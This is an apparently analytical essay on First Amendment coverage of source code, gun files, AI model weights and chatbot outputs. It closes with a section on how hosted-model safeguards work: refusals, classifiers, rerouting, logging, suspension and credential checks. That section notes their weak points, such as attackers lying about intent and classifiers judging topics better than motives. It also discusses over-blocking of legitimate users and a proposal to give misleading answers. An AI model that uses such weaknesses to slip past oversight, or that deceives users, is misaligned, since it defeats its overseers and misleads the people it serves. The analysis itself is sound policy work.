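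On the second question, the export rules failed as a prior restraint. Under Supreme Court cases that began with film censorship, a licensing body must decide within a short, fixed time, and the applicant must be able to go to court promptly. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide, but it could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline. Courts could not review a refusal, and officials could refuse any export they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. The State Department's arms licences still leave officials about as much discretion. It made no difference to Fletcher that the rules covered only exports, because they treated an open web page as an export and the right at stake was Bernstein's right to speak.

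The ruling was narrower than the slogan "code is speech", which people often trace to it. The majority gave no opinion on object code. The government had not made the argument most likely to justify a prior restraint, that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the country. The judges also disagreed about how code's function affects its protection. Judge Myron Bright, who joined the majority, thought that the First Amendment did not protect code's role in controlling computers, and Judge Thomas Nelson, who dissented, called encryption source code "a building tool".

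On 30 September 1999, less than five months after Bernstein won, Chief Judge Hug withdrew the opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* because most of the court's active judges had voted to rehear the case. The rehearing never took place because the case became moot. Lawyers still cite Fletcher's reasoning, but courts don't have to follow it.

### A law professor's web page

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 he asked the Commerce Department to classify five programs, and it ruled that four were on the control list. It also ruled that he could freely export the printed first chapter of his textbook, but would need a licence to export an electronic copy if it contained listed software. Karn had received almost the same answer three years earlier.

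A federal judge in Ohio ruled against Junger, reasoning that the code's function outweighed its expressive side. The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley*. Judge Boyce Martin (2000) compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Because the First Amendment clearly covers music, he reasoned, it also covers the source code that programmers use to communicate. He held that courts should consider the code's function later, when they weigh the government's reasons for the rule.

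That question called for intermediate scrutiny. Martin wrote that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural", and that its rule will relieve them "in a direct and material way". Under this test a court would have to consider Karn's point that foreigners could already get the code, which Richey had declined to weigh. Martin accepted that national security could still outweigh free speech, but found the evidence inconclusive. The Commerce Department had loosened its rules that January, so he sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new ones. The decision is still binding on federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, but the court did not decide whether any encryption licence was lawful.

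### A program that unlocked DVDs

The next dispute was about film piracy. Studios encrypted their DVDs with a system called CSS and gave the keys only to manufacturers who promised to keep them secret. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, worked with two people he had met online to extract the keys from a licensed software player. He apparently wanted to watch DVDs on computers running Linux, which had no licensed player. His program, DeCSS, copied a film onto a hard drive with almost no loss of quality.

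That November Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, wrote an online article about DeCSS and attached both the source code and the object code. He said that a journalist had to show the evidence, and that leaving out the code would have been like running a story about a picture without printing the picture. Hundreds of other websites posted the program, and many ignored the studios' letters demanding its removal. The studios then sued Corley under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that bans trafficking in tools designed mainly to get around copy protection. The trial judge barred him from posting the program or knowingly linking to sites that had it.

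In *Universal v Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld that order. The court found that whether the First Amendment covers code depends on whom the programmer is addressing. Commands to a computer are never speech, while what a program conveys to its ordinary user may or may not be. Code that one programmer shows another is speech, and the court included object code because some programmers can read it. DeCSS therefore qualified as speech at the first step of the analysis.

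At the second step, the court applied intermediate scrutiny and found that the law covered DeCSS only because the program could make a computer unlock a film. Because the law targeted that function rather than any idea in the code, the court upheld the ban, even though Corley had a strong claim to be a journalist. By then DeCSS was widely available online, so the order against him probably did little to keep it from anyone who wanted it.

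According to Defense Distributed's petition, the appeals court in Washington, DC, said in *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022) that every appeals court to consider the matter had agreed that writing and sharing code was speech. Neither side in that case had disputed the point.

### The Third Circuit's ruling of February 2026

The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, broke with that consensus on 12 February 2026. Judge Cheryl Krause wrote for all three judges that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but that courts cannot assume it does because code is "inherently functional". The amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent", and anyone challenging a rule on First Amendment grounds must show that it burdens a use of their code that communicates ideas.

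Krause's main reason was that code now runs cars, search engines and household appliances. Building a car engine is not in itself expressive, and neither is writing code that does a similar job. An act does not become speech merely because it could teach somebody something. Krause borrowed the legal scholar Orin Kerr's observation that robbing a bank is the most instructive way to teach someone how to rob one. If all code counted as speech, people who write ransomware or make defective software could raise a constitutional defence.

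The court also rejected Martin's comparison with sheet music. Krause granted that it had intuitive appeal but held that it failed because a score has no purely functional use. She reasoned that composing and playing music are always expressive, and that writing a score cannot by itself carry out a purely inexpressive task. This answer is only partly convincing. As Fletcher had observed, source code also does nothing until someone compiles and runs it. And Martin used the score mainly to show that a text can be speech even if most people cannot read it, which Krause did not dispute. Her stronger point is that some code, unlike music, has no human audience.

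The plaintiffs also argued more broadly that their files were information and that all information is speech. They cited two Supreme Court cases, one about a recording of an intercepted phone call and the other about pharmacies' sales of data on doctors' prescriptions. Krause read both narrowly. The phone call concerned a union's pay talks, a classic subject of public debate, and the law restricting the pharmacies' sales failed because the state wanted to suppress a marketing message it disliked.

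Krause found a closer parallel in navigation charts, which some judges have treated as products, like a compass, rather than as expression. The leading case on charts was a suit by readers who had been poisoned after relying on a book about mushrooms. The judges contrasted the book with charts only to explain when a publisher should pay for a mistake, and did not address whether a state may forbid people to publish a chart.

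Under the ruling, a court must look at five things:

1. the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
2. how people use it in context;
3. who is communicating with whom, for example a programmer with a person or a person with a machine;
4. its purpose, which may be to perform a function, express an idea or both;
5. what, if anything, it communicates.

Krause did not say how much weight each factor carries or how many a plaintiff must satisfy. The court did not apply the factors to gun files because the complaint contained too few facts. The plaintiffs listed file formats without saying which were printer-ready and which were editable models. They referred to "files concerning" the Liberator pistol, which could have meant a history of the gun. They also claimed, without supporting facts, that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political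 value "in the abstract". The trial judge had offered them a chance to amend the complaint and told them what to add. They declined, so the Third Circuit upheld a dismissal that prevents them from bringing the same claims again. It did not decide whether gun files are speech, or whether New Jersey's law would pass any level of scrutiny.

The plaintiffs' other claims failed too. They argued that a ban on files that "may be used" to program a printer was too vague, because a file useful to one programmer may be useless to another. The court replied that the test is whether the file can program a printer to make a gun part, whatever else it can do, and that juries routinely settle such factual questions. The plaintiffs' claim under the right to bear arms failed because nobody in the case claimed to have tried to print a gun and been stopped by the law.

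### Three items under the five factors

The following table applies the factors to three files in ordinary settings.

| Factor | Encryption routine with explanatory comments, posted by a researcher | Printer-ready gun file, sent to a customer | Read-me text on gun law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Source code, with notes that the computer ignores | A list of machine movements | Plain English |
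| Use in context | Colleagues study, test and criticise it | The customer loads it into a printer | People read it |
| Who communicates with whom | Programmer to programmer | Designer to machine, through the customer | Writer to reader |
| Purpose | To explain a method and to encrypt | To make a gun part | To inform |
| What it communicates | How the cipher works | The part's shape, to the few who can read the file | What the law requires |
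| Does the First Amendment apply? | Almost certainly | Probably not | Yes |

The read-me text is easy to classify as speech, and New Jersey's law does not restrict it anyway, since no printer can make a gun from it. The encryption routine should easily pass the Third Circuit's test. Bernstein could probably have passed it, because he had expert testimony, an audience of cryptographers, a program that could not yet encrypt anything and a political point to make.

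The gun file is harder to classify than the table suggests. Defense Distributed says that its files do not run by themselves, and that making a gun also takes other software, hardware, materials and human judgement. The Second Circuit had held that the momentary human act needed to start a program does not turn its function into speech, and pressing "print" seems no different. But assembling one of the newer hybrid guns takes much longer. An editable model, which designers study and alter, also has a better claim to be speech than a printer-ready file because it is closer to source code, although the Third Circuit warned that design files may not fit neatly into the distinction between source code and object code.

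The same file can also count as speech in one setting and not in another. A gun file attached to an article on whether 3D-printed guns work would convey something to human readers, as Corley's article did. An encryption routine inside a banking app, which no customer will read, might not be covered. This follows from the court's view that coverage depends on use, but a publisher whose readers include both researchers and people with 3D printers has to guess in advance which use a judge will consider important, and in New Jersey a wrong guess could mean prison.

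### Where function belongs

Defense Distributed objects that the Third Circuit considered the code's function too early in its analysis. Under *Junger*, code that communicates is speech, and what else it does matters only when a court decides whether the government may regulate it. The company compares code with incitement and threats. Both have practical effects, sometimes terrible ones, but the Supreme Court still treats them as speech and asks when the government may punish them. The company also notes that the Court has refused to exclude new media such as films, the internet and video games from First Amendment protection.

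The comparison with threats is weaker than it looks, because a threat does harm only if somebody understands it, whereas ransomware locks a hospital's files even if nobody reads its code. A court could reasonably consider this difference at the first step. But much code both communicates with people and operates machines, and the company has a stronger argument when it says that the precision that lets code communicate clearly also lets a machine run it. A judge who must put such code into one category before hearing any evidence may well choose the wrong one.

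Asking first whether the First Amendment covers code matters most when a government cannot show that its rule works. Nobody has measured whether bans on gun files reduce the number of printed guns. If the First Amendment covers the files, New Jersey would have to show that its ban relieves a real harm. A court might apply strict scrutiny if it decided that the ban targeted the files' subject rather than their function. If the files are not covered, the state never has to produce that evidence. Coverage matters even more for licensing, because the rule against prior restraint protects only speech. The deadlines and court review that Fletcher demanded apply only if the First Amendment covers the code.

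Governments can still regulate code that the First Amendment covers. Corley lost under intermediate scrutiny, and the Supreme Court deferred heavily to national security officials when it applied that test to TikTok. Martin's approach would therefore probably leave most laws against malicious software standing, but the state would have to justify them. Its drawback is that people could bring a constitutional challenge against almost any rule on software, including routine ones.

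The plaintiffs also say that the Third Circuit requires an expert-level technical explanation before a case has properly begun. That could seriously burden someone who only wants to receive a file. The objection seems weaker coming from Defense Distributed, which publishes the files, knows which ones a printer accepts, and turned down the chance to identify them.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

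The February ruling left New Jersey's ban in force but did not approve it, although the headline of Courthouse News Service's *Third Circuit backs New Jersey's crackdown on 3D-printed gun code* (2026) suggests that it did. In *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026), the Second Amendment Foundation, the company's co-plaintiff, attributes the dismissal largely to legal technicalities and gaps in the facts. That account is fair but incomplete, because the ruling also set a new test for code. Two weeks later, the Florida court hearing CTRLPew's case called that test persuasive and denied the publisher temporary relief.

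The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case on 10 April 2026, and the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take it on 10 August. Their petition, No. 26-184, first asks whether code that communicates must also be proven expressive before the First Amendment covers it. The Shooting Wire's *SAF Seeks Supreme Court Review in 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' view that the files deserve the same protection as a book. The second question is which court should have heard the case. The Fifth Circuit held in 2022 that a Texas judge had been wrong to send the case to New Jersey, and the New Jersey court then refused three times to send it back. The Supreme Court could return the case to Texas on that ground without ruling on the code question.

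Defense Distributed calls the case ideal for settling the disagreement with *Junger*, and the Third Circuit did reject the Sixth Circuit's rule by name. But *Junger* concerned source code that a professor wanted to use in teaching, and the government conceded that such code could convey ideas. The Sixth Circuit therefore might not extend its rule to a printer-ready gun file. The justices would also have few facts about what the files contain, because Defense Distributed lost in the lower courts on a thin complaint.

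New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but on 24 September, a day after scheduling the petition for discussion, the Court asked the state for a response. Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, on a gun-rights website, notes that a single justice can prompt such a request, so it shows some interest but does not mean that the Court will take the case. The docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that the state filed its brief opposing review on 25 November and that the Court had not ruled on the petition by 2 December.

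If the Court declines to hear the case, that will not mean it agrees with the Third Circuit. The five factors will continue to bind federal judges in New Jersey and in Delaware, which has a similar ban on gun files, while *Junger* remains the rule in Ohio. A professor in Cleveland who posts source code would have First Amendment coverage from the start, but one in Princeton would first have to prove that the same code expresses something.

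## Whether model weights and model outputs are speech

Courts that have called source code speech were considering text that programmers write for each other to read. People do not write an AI model's weights in that sense, and they cannot read them. Anyone can read a model's outputs, but it is unclear who, if anyone, is speaking. No court seems to have ruled on weights, and the few American rulings on outputs mostly come from early stages of lawsuits, so lawyers and scholars are largely predicting what judges will do.

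### Numbers that nobody reads

In early 2024 a Commerce Department agency asked for comments on open-weight models. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, led a reply that relied on the encryption cases to warn that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, answered that those cases do not extend to weights, because weights only tell a computer how to turn a prompt into an answer. Rozenshtein printed the source code of a toy model and then its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert learns nothing from looking at the weights.

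A person could still learn something by experimenting with the weights. Rozenshtein replies with Orin Kerr's argument, which the Third Circuit later borrowed, that people can learn from taking a padlock apart but this does not make a padlock speech.

Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. The first is that someone might release weights as a protest against AI regulation. A court would then apply intermediate scrutiny, which the regulation could well survive. The second is that a restriction might stop people from using a model at all. The government could not ban a video game on the ground that nobody reads its object code, and the same may be true of a language model. Rozenshtein thinks the second exception rarely matters, because most people use hosted models and don't need the weights.

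That answer depends on hosted models staying available. It would not help a researcher who has to examine a model's internals, and it would help no one if the government restricted the hosted version too.

### Why some lawyers expect strict scrutiny

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, distinguishes a model's algorithms, the instructions a computer carries out, from its weights, which are data. He thinks the government can regulate most algorithms under intermediate scrutiny, because courts already treat instructions that way. But a language model's weights encode an enormous body of human writing that people selected. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court's majority said that compiling other people's speech is itself expressive. Paradis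 argues that if both the writing and its selection are speech, the weights are speech too, and laws aimed at the size or release of language models must pass strict scrutiny.

Rozenshtein, with the law professors Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, had objected that humans don't write weights and can't read them. Paradis replies that nobody can read the pits on a CD either. The First Amendment covers music even though music has no literal meaning. Weights can also carry a point of view, since a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. Chinese officials vet models for this reason.

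The comparison with a CD is the weaker part of this reply. A CD player plays back what somebody recorded, while a model produces sentences that nobody put into it, and they vary with the prompt. Paradis accepts that models abstract much more than a recording does, but sees nothing in existing doctrine that makes the difference matter. The point about viewpoint is stronger. It would be a very good argument against a government that licensed models according to their politics, but a weaker one against a rule that depends on whether a model can break into computers, because officials would say, as they did about TikTok, that their concern has nothing to do with anyone's opinions.

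EFF objected to the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models partly because it believes that freedom of expression requires access to important software tools, including language models. This argument hardly depends on whether anyone can read the weights, so it applies to hosted models as much as to downloadable ones. EFF does accept that real cybersecurity risks may eventually justify limited regulation, provided the rules are clear and treat companies alike.

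### What a licence to release a model would need

People who want governments to license AI models have also had to consider these objections. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) looked for legal ways to require government approval before a company trains a powerful model, releases its weights or sells access to it. Scher also co-wrote *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, so he has reason to hope that such rules survive in court. He and Mark nevertheless advise lawmakers to assume that the First Amendment strongly protects AI models.

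Mark and Scher predict that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights but does protect the algorithms for training and running a model, which engineers write in readable code and discuss with each other. This is nearly the reverse of Paradis's ranking. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) agree with Mark and Scher about weights and describe sharing them as conduct.

Research papers have the strongest claim to being speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat an order classifying AI research as a prior restraint. The government would then have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979, a judge found that the government had met this standard and barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar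 material, so no higher court reviewed the order. Mark and Scher doubted in 2025 that the government had evidence of AI's destructive power comparable to its evidence about the bomb.

If Mark and Scher are right, the government could control a model's weights more easily than a paper explaining how to build the model. But a competitor with enough computing power might need only the paper to build it.

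A licence for releasing models would be easier to defend than secrecy about research. If the First Amendment applies, Mark and Scher say, the licensing law should meet four conditions:

1. It sets clear standards for approval and refusal.
2. Officials decide promptly.
3. The applicant can go to court.
4. The government has to justify a refusal.

Judge Fletcher found in Bernstein's case that the Commerce Department's old encryption licences did not meet most of these conditions. Mark and Scher think the conditions are unnecessary if a licence has nothing to do with content.

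It would be hard to show that a rule for language models doesn't regulate content, because officials would test a model by reading what it writes. A test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon looks like a rule about content, which brings strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher would argue that the test targets dangerous conduct, but they think a court could go either way. They think the rule could survive even strict scrutiny, because in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring the government to prove that an attack was imminent. They expect judges to be more convinced by the danger of a model helping with biological weapons than by the danger of one escaping human control.

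### Who speaks when a model answers

*Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three parties whose rights might be at stake when a chatbot produces text: the chatbot, its developer and its user. Hardly anyone has claimed in court that the chatbot itself has rights.

The argument that a model is its developer's speech rests on the choices the developer makes in building it. FIRE, a free-speech group, treats training and tuning a model as the developer's expression in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). In *AI + 1A* (2026), Corbin Barthold makes a similar argument from *NetChoice*, citing a company's choices of training data, goals and guardrails for its model. Barthold later joined NetChoice, the industry group that brought that case.

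This argument suits general policies better than individual answers. A company that trains its chatbot to refuse questions about nerve gas has made a decision that resembles an editor's, but it hasn't decided on most of the sentences the chatbot writes, and usually no employee has seen them. A company that claims to be the speaker also takes on responsibility for what is said. A Munich court ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries. Glyn Moody (2026) explained in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* that the court considered the summaries Google's own content.

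Mark and Scher prefer to treat the user as the speaker. A person who uses a model to draft a leaflet and hands it out is clearly speaking, much as a painter expresses something with a brush, even if the model does more of the work than a brush does. But many people ask chatbots about things they don't know, and someone who asks how to treat a burn is trying to learn, not to express anything.

Model outputs may not be speech because there may be no speaker. Lawyers for the mother in the main American case argued that a language model has no intentions. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case*, they relied partly on an old ruling about a supposedly talking cat, which the company dismissed as three sentences in a humorous footnote. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* sets out the more serious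 version of the argument, which draws on a 2021 paper comparing language models to parrots and holds that the models assemble likely sequences of words without meaning anything by them.

Companies can avoid the dispute over who is speaking by relying on listeners' rights. The Supreme Court has upheld Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, whatever rights its foreign authors had. By the same reasoning, users would have a right to read a chatbot's answers, whoever the speaker is. The main objection is that a person wrote the propaganda, while a chatbot's answers may not have a human author. Mark and Scher add that hearing a tree fall does not make the crash speech, although they consider the listener's right perhaps the best argument for protecting outputs.

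The risk of government censorship is also a good reason to give outputs some First Amendment protection, even if nobody can name the speaker. EFF and CDT warned in a 2025 court brief that, if the First Amendment does not cover outputs at all, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. Megan Iorio of EPIC, who favours neither extreme, told a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel that officials' wish to control what people read is probably the largest danger.

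Classifying model weights and outputs as speech does not settle which rules survive, because a court must still weigh the government's reasons for them. The right to receive information, for example, does not entitle a burglar to an accomplice's floor plan.

### What courts have decided about outputs

The first American court to face the question declined to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. She alleged that he had become addicted to the company's app, which lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case.

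In a 21 May 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to assume that everything Garcia alleged was true, and she let most of the claims proceed. The Free Speech Center at MTSU reported that she found users have a right to receive the chatbots' "speech" and that the company could assert this right for them. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

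She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a defective product, as long as the claims concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, and not the ideas in the conversations. Under this product theory, a plaintiff can win without the court deciding whether the words were speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* and other commentaries try to explain how the two parts of the ruling fit together.

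In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman attacked nearly every part of this. He wrote that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the real question is whose speech they are. He also thinks the line between a product's design and its content is illusory, because nobody can describe what is wrong with a chatbot without discussing what it tells people. That is true of a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but less so of a missing age check, which a court can assess without reading any conversation. Goldman doubted that governments could require such checks online at all. A month later, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites.

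Conway only declined to find the outputs protected, though the Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring the suit, told its readers that she had found them unprotected. The parties settled in January 2026, and *The Listener’s First Amendment* notes that no appeals court has reviewed her ruling.

Later cases have not filled the gap. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in a man's killing of his mother and himself. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the judge declined to pause the suit because related state cases would not resolve every claim, a reason unrelated to speech. In July Google failed to end a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's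 AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Defamation suits rest on the premise that outputs can do what speech does, but they do not decide whether the Constitution protects those outputs.

A better test may come from a lawsuit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, and its defence is that it could not have known the plan and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October 2026 the widow argued that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI that month (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), so judges will have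 more chances to address the issue.

### Which limits on outputs could survive

Even people who think the First Amendment covers model outputs accept some limits. Lyons (2026) argues in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that courts should look at a rule's purpose and its effect on speech.

Rules that punish people who knowingly help with a crime are the easiest to defend. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the families of three murder victims from suing the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual that a contract killer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended criminals to use the book and knew they would.

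Congress wrote a similar requirement into a 1999 law on bomb-making. The law makes it a federal crime to teach others to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or to distribute information about making them, if the person intends the information to serve a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient plans one. A chemistry teacher who explains why some compounds explode, without that intent or knowledge, does not violate the law.

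These laws fit a user who gets bomb instructions from a chatbot and passes them to a would-be bomber, but they fit the company behind the chatbot badly. Its staff usually do not know who is asking or why, and they do not want anyone to build a bomb. Even if a user describes a plan in the conversation, a court would have to decide whether the company *knows* something that only its software has processed. If a safety team reads flagged conversations, the company learns more, which gives a plaintiff more evidence against it. The developer of an open-weight model does not see what people do with their copies.

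A legislature that wants to keep chatbots from explaining how to make a weapon must therefore regulate the answer itself, whatever the company intended. Paradis thinks existing cases would support laws against generating instructions for making illegal drugs, evading tax or hiring a killer. That may be too optimistic, because courts in such cases have often relied on proof that the defendant meant to help, and a flat ban on outputs would not require that proof. Mark and Scher expect a ban on weapons instructions to face strict scrutiny but think a narrow one could pass.

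A ban on a whole topic would be the hardest to defend. If a state forbade chatbots to discuss dangerous pathogens, the ban would stop them from answering nurses, students and people worried about an outbreak, while libraries could still lend books with the same facts. A court would find that the law restricted too much speech and still left the information available. The state would do better to forbid only detailed production instructions for a short list of weapons, and to show that a chatbot helps people make those weapons more than a book does.

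### When officials ask for a refusal

AI companies already refuse many of these requests without a law. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so a user has no free-speech claim against the provider of a chatbot that declines a question. The company may have a free-speech right to refuse. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) reasons that, if refusing content is editorial judgement, government efforts to compel or restructure it are presumptively unconstitutional. In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose protected social media platforms' decisions to block content but not their decisions to recommend it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), whose author thought the ruling very bad.

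The position changes if a company refuses because officials have threatened it. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech for them. The National Rifle Association had alleged that a New York regulator threatened insurers that did business with the group. Officials may still try to persuade a company, for example by telling it that its model explains how to make nerve gas and asking it to stop, but they cannot threaten to deny it an export licence if it declines.

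Chatbot users would find such pressure hard to prove, especially where the company had its own reasons to refuse a request. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also in 2024, people who said officials had pushed social media companies to remove posts lost because they could not trace the removals to the government. An AI company would have better evidence than its users, but it may prefer not to sue a government that buys its products and regulates its exports.

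Anthropic is the exception so far, and in its case officials wanted fewer refusals. The company would not let the Pentagon use its models to kill people autonomously or to spy on Americans. The government then designated it a "supply chain risk", which in effect barred agencies and contractors from doing business with it. EFF, which filed briefs supporting Anthropic, calls this unconstitutional retaliation and puts the potential cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. A court temporarily blocked the sanctions with a preliminary injunction.

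## Limiting what hosted models will tell their users

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can refuse a dangerous one, pass it to a weaker model or close the sender's account. Anthropic has described its checks in unusual detail for Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026. Fable 5 is in the same class as Mythos, but Anthropic sells it to the general public.

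### From request to suspension

A user might ask Fable 5 to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, for a web server that hospitals use.

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, which works best when a request is openly harmful. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the company's previous model. But as Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, a model infers who is asking, and why, from text that the user supplies, and an attacker can lie.

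Classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort text into categories, then check the request separately. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that they run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. They should catch the exploit request even if the model would have answered it. But they recognise topics much better than motives, and a web page the user didn't write can trigger one.

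Classifiers can also stop a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question partway through, but by then the user has already received the first part.

In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request usually goes to a less capable model, and the user sees a notice. Requests about hacking techniques currently go to Claude Opus 4.8, and those about biology go to Claude Opus 5. Both models have their own safeguards and may also refuse. Rerouting still gives some help to users whom the classifier blocked by mistake, but it withholds only the capabilities that Fable has beyond Opus.

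The provider also keeps records. According to *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic decided to keep business customers' data for 30 days to help manage malicious activity. With records, a provider can detect a pattern across many conversations that it couldn't see in any single request, but usually only after the user has received some answers.

Finally, the provider can suspend the account. OpenAI can also take the milder step of making its model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers risky. Suspending an account may not keep the person out if the provider never checked who they were.

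A gun-file publisher can use only a small part of this system. Defense Distributed screens its visitors only before sending a file, and after that the customer has a complete copy and never needs to contact the company again. If the company later learns that the customer is dangerous, it can refuse to send another file but cannot change the first. By contrast, when Anthropic rewrites its rules, the new ones apply to every user's next question. The developer of an open-weight model is in much the same position as the gun-file publisher, although it can leave dangerous material out of the training data before release.

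### The same question from a defender and an attacker

A security tester whom the hospital has hired and a criminal who plans to hold it to ransom may need the same exploit, which makes it dual-use. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
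| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking into it | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow |

Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate and harmful high-risk requests differ only in who is doing the work and who authorised it. Because a classifier cannot reliably determine this, the company blocks some requests that it would prefer to allow. It calls these the "safety margin", which it made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

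Beneficial research in biology can also require working with dangerous materials. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

A filter on questions has the same weakness as a printer that checks for gun parts: when misuse is rare, even an accurate one mostly stops legitimate users. Suppose a provider receives a million security questions a week, of which 1,000 come from attackers. Its filter blocks 95% of the attackers' questions and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It stops 950 dangerous questions and 19,980 legitimate ones, or about 21 legitimate questions for every dangerous one. As a formula:

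share of blocks that are correct = *pt* ÷ (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of questions that come from attackers, *t* is the share of attackers' questions that the filter catches, and *f* is the share of legitimate questions that it wrongly blocks. With these figures the result is 4.5%. Heavy users are the most likely to be affected by wrongful blocks. If the errors are independent, a defender who asks 40 questions in a day has a 55% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once.

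Now suppose the provider widens its safety margin, so that the filter catches 99% of the attackers' questions but blocks 10% of the legitimate ones. Each week it stops 40 more dangerous questions and blocks 79,920 more legitimate ones, or nearly 2,000 for each extra dangerous question stopped. That trade-off could be sensible if one of the 40 might lead to a pandemic, but probably not if they would lead to vandalised websites.

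Anthropic accepted this kind of trade-off when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It said at the time that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most people do not ask about biology, so that average is a poor guide to how often the safeguards affected biologists. In August the company rewrote the rules that the biology classifier learns from, retrained it and reported about 85% fewer reroutings to a weaker model in its tests. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results benefited most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic admitted that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

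A provider can also block people without telling them. Fable 5 originally had a hidden safeguard on requests about developing advanced AI models. After AI researchers protested, Anthropic made it visible and apologised (Fortune, 2026). Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that attackers recognise a refusal and look elsewhere, so a plausible but misleading answer might deter them better. With the error rates in the first example, that policy would mislead 21 legitimate users for every attacker, and some of those users might be doctors or engineers who act on the answer.

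### Checking who is asking

If the question does not reveal who is asking, the provider can check the user's credentials separately. Wybitul proposes sorting a model's answers into risk categories and releasing the risky ones only to users with matching credentials. Everyday questions would need no check, a question about advanced virology might need proof that the user works at a recognised research institution, and the model would refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone. Wybitul accepts that users would lose some privacy and that access would be unequal. An independent researcher, for example, may have good reasons for asking but no institution to vouch for them.

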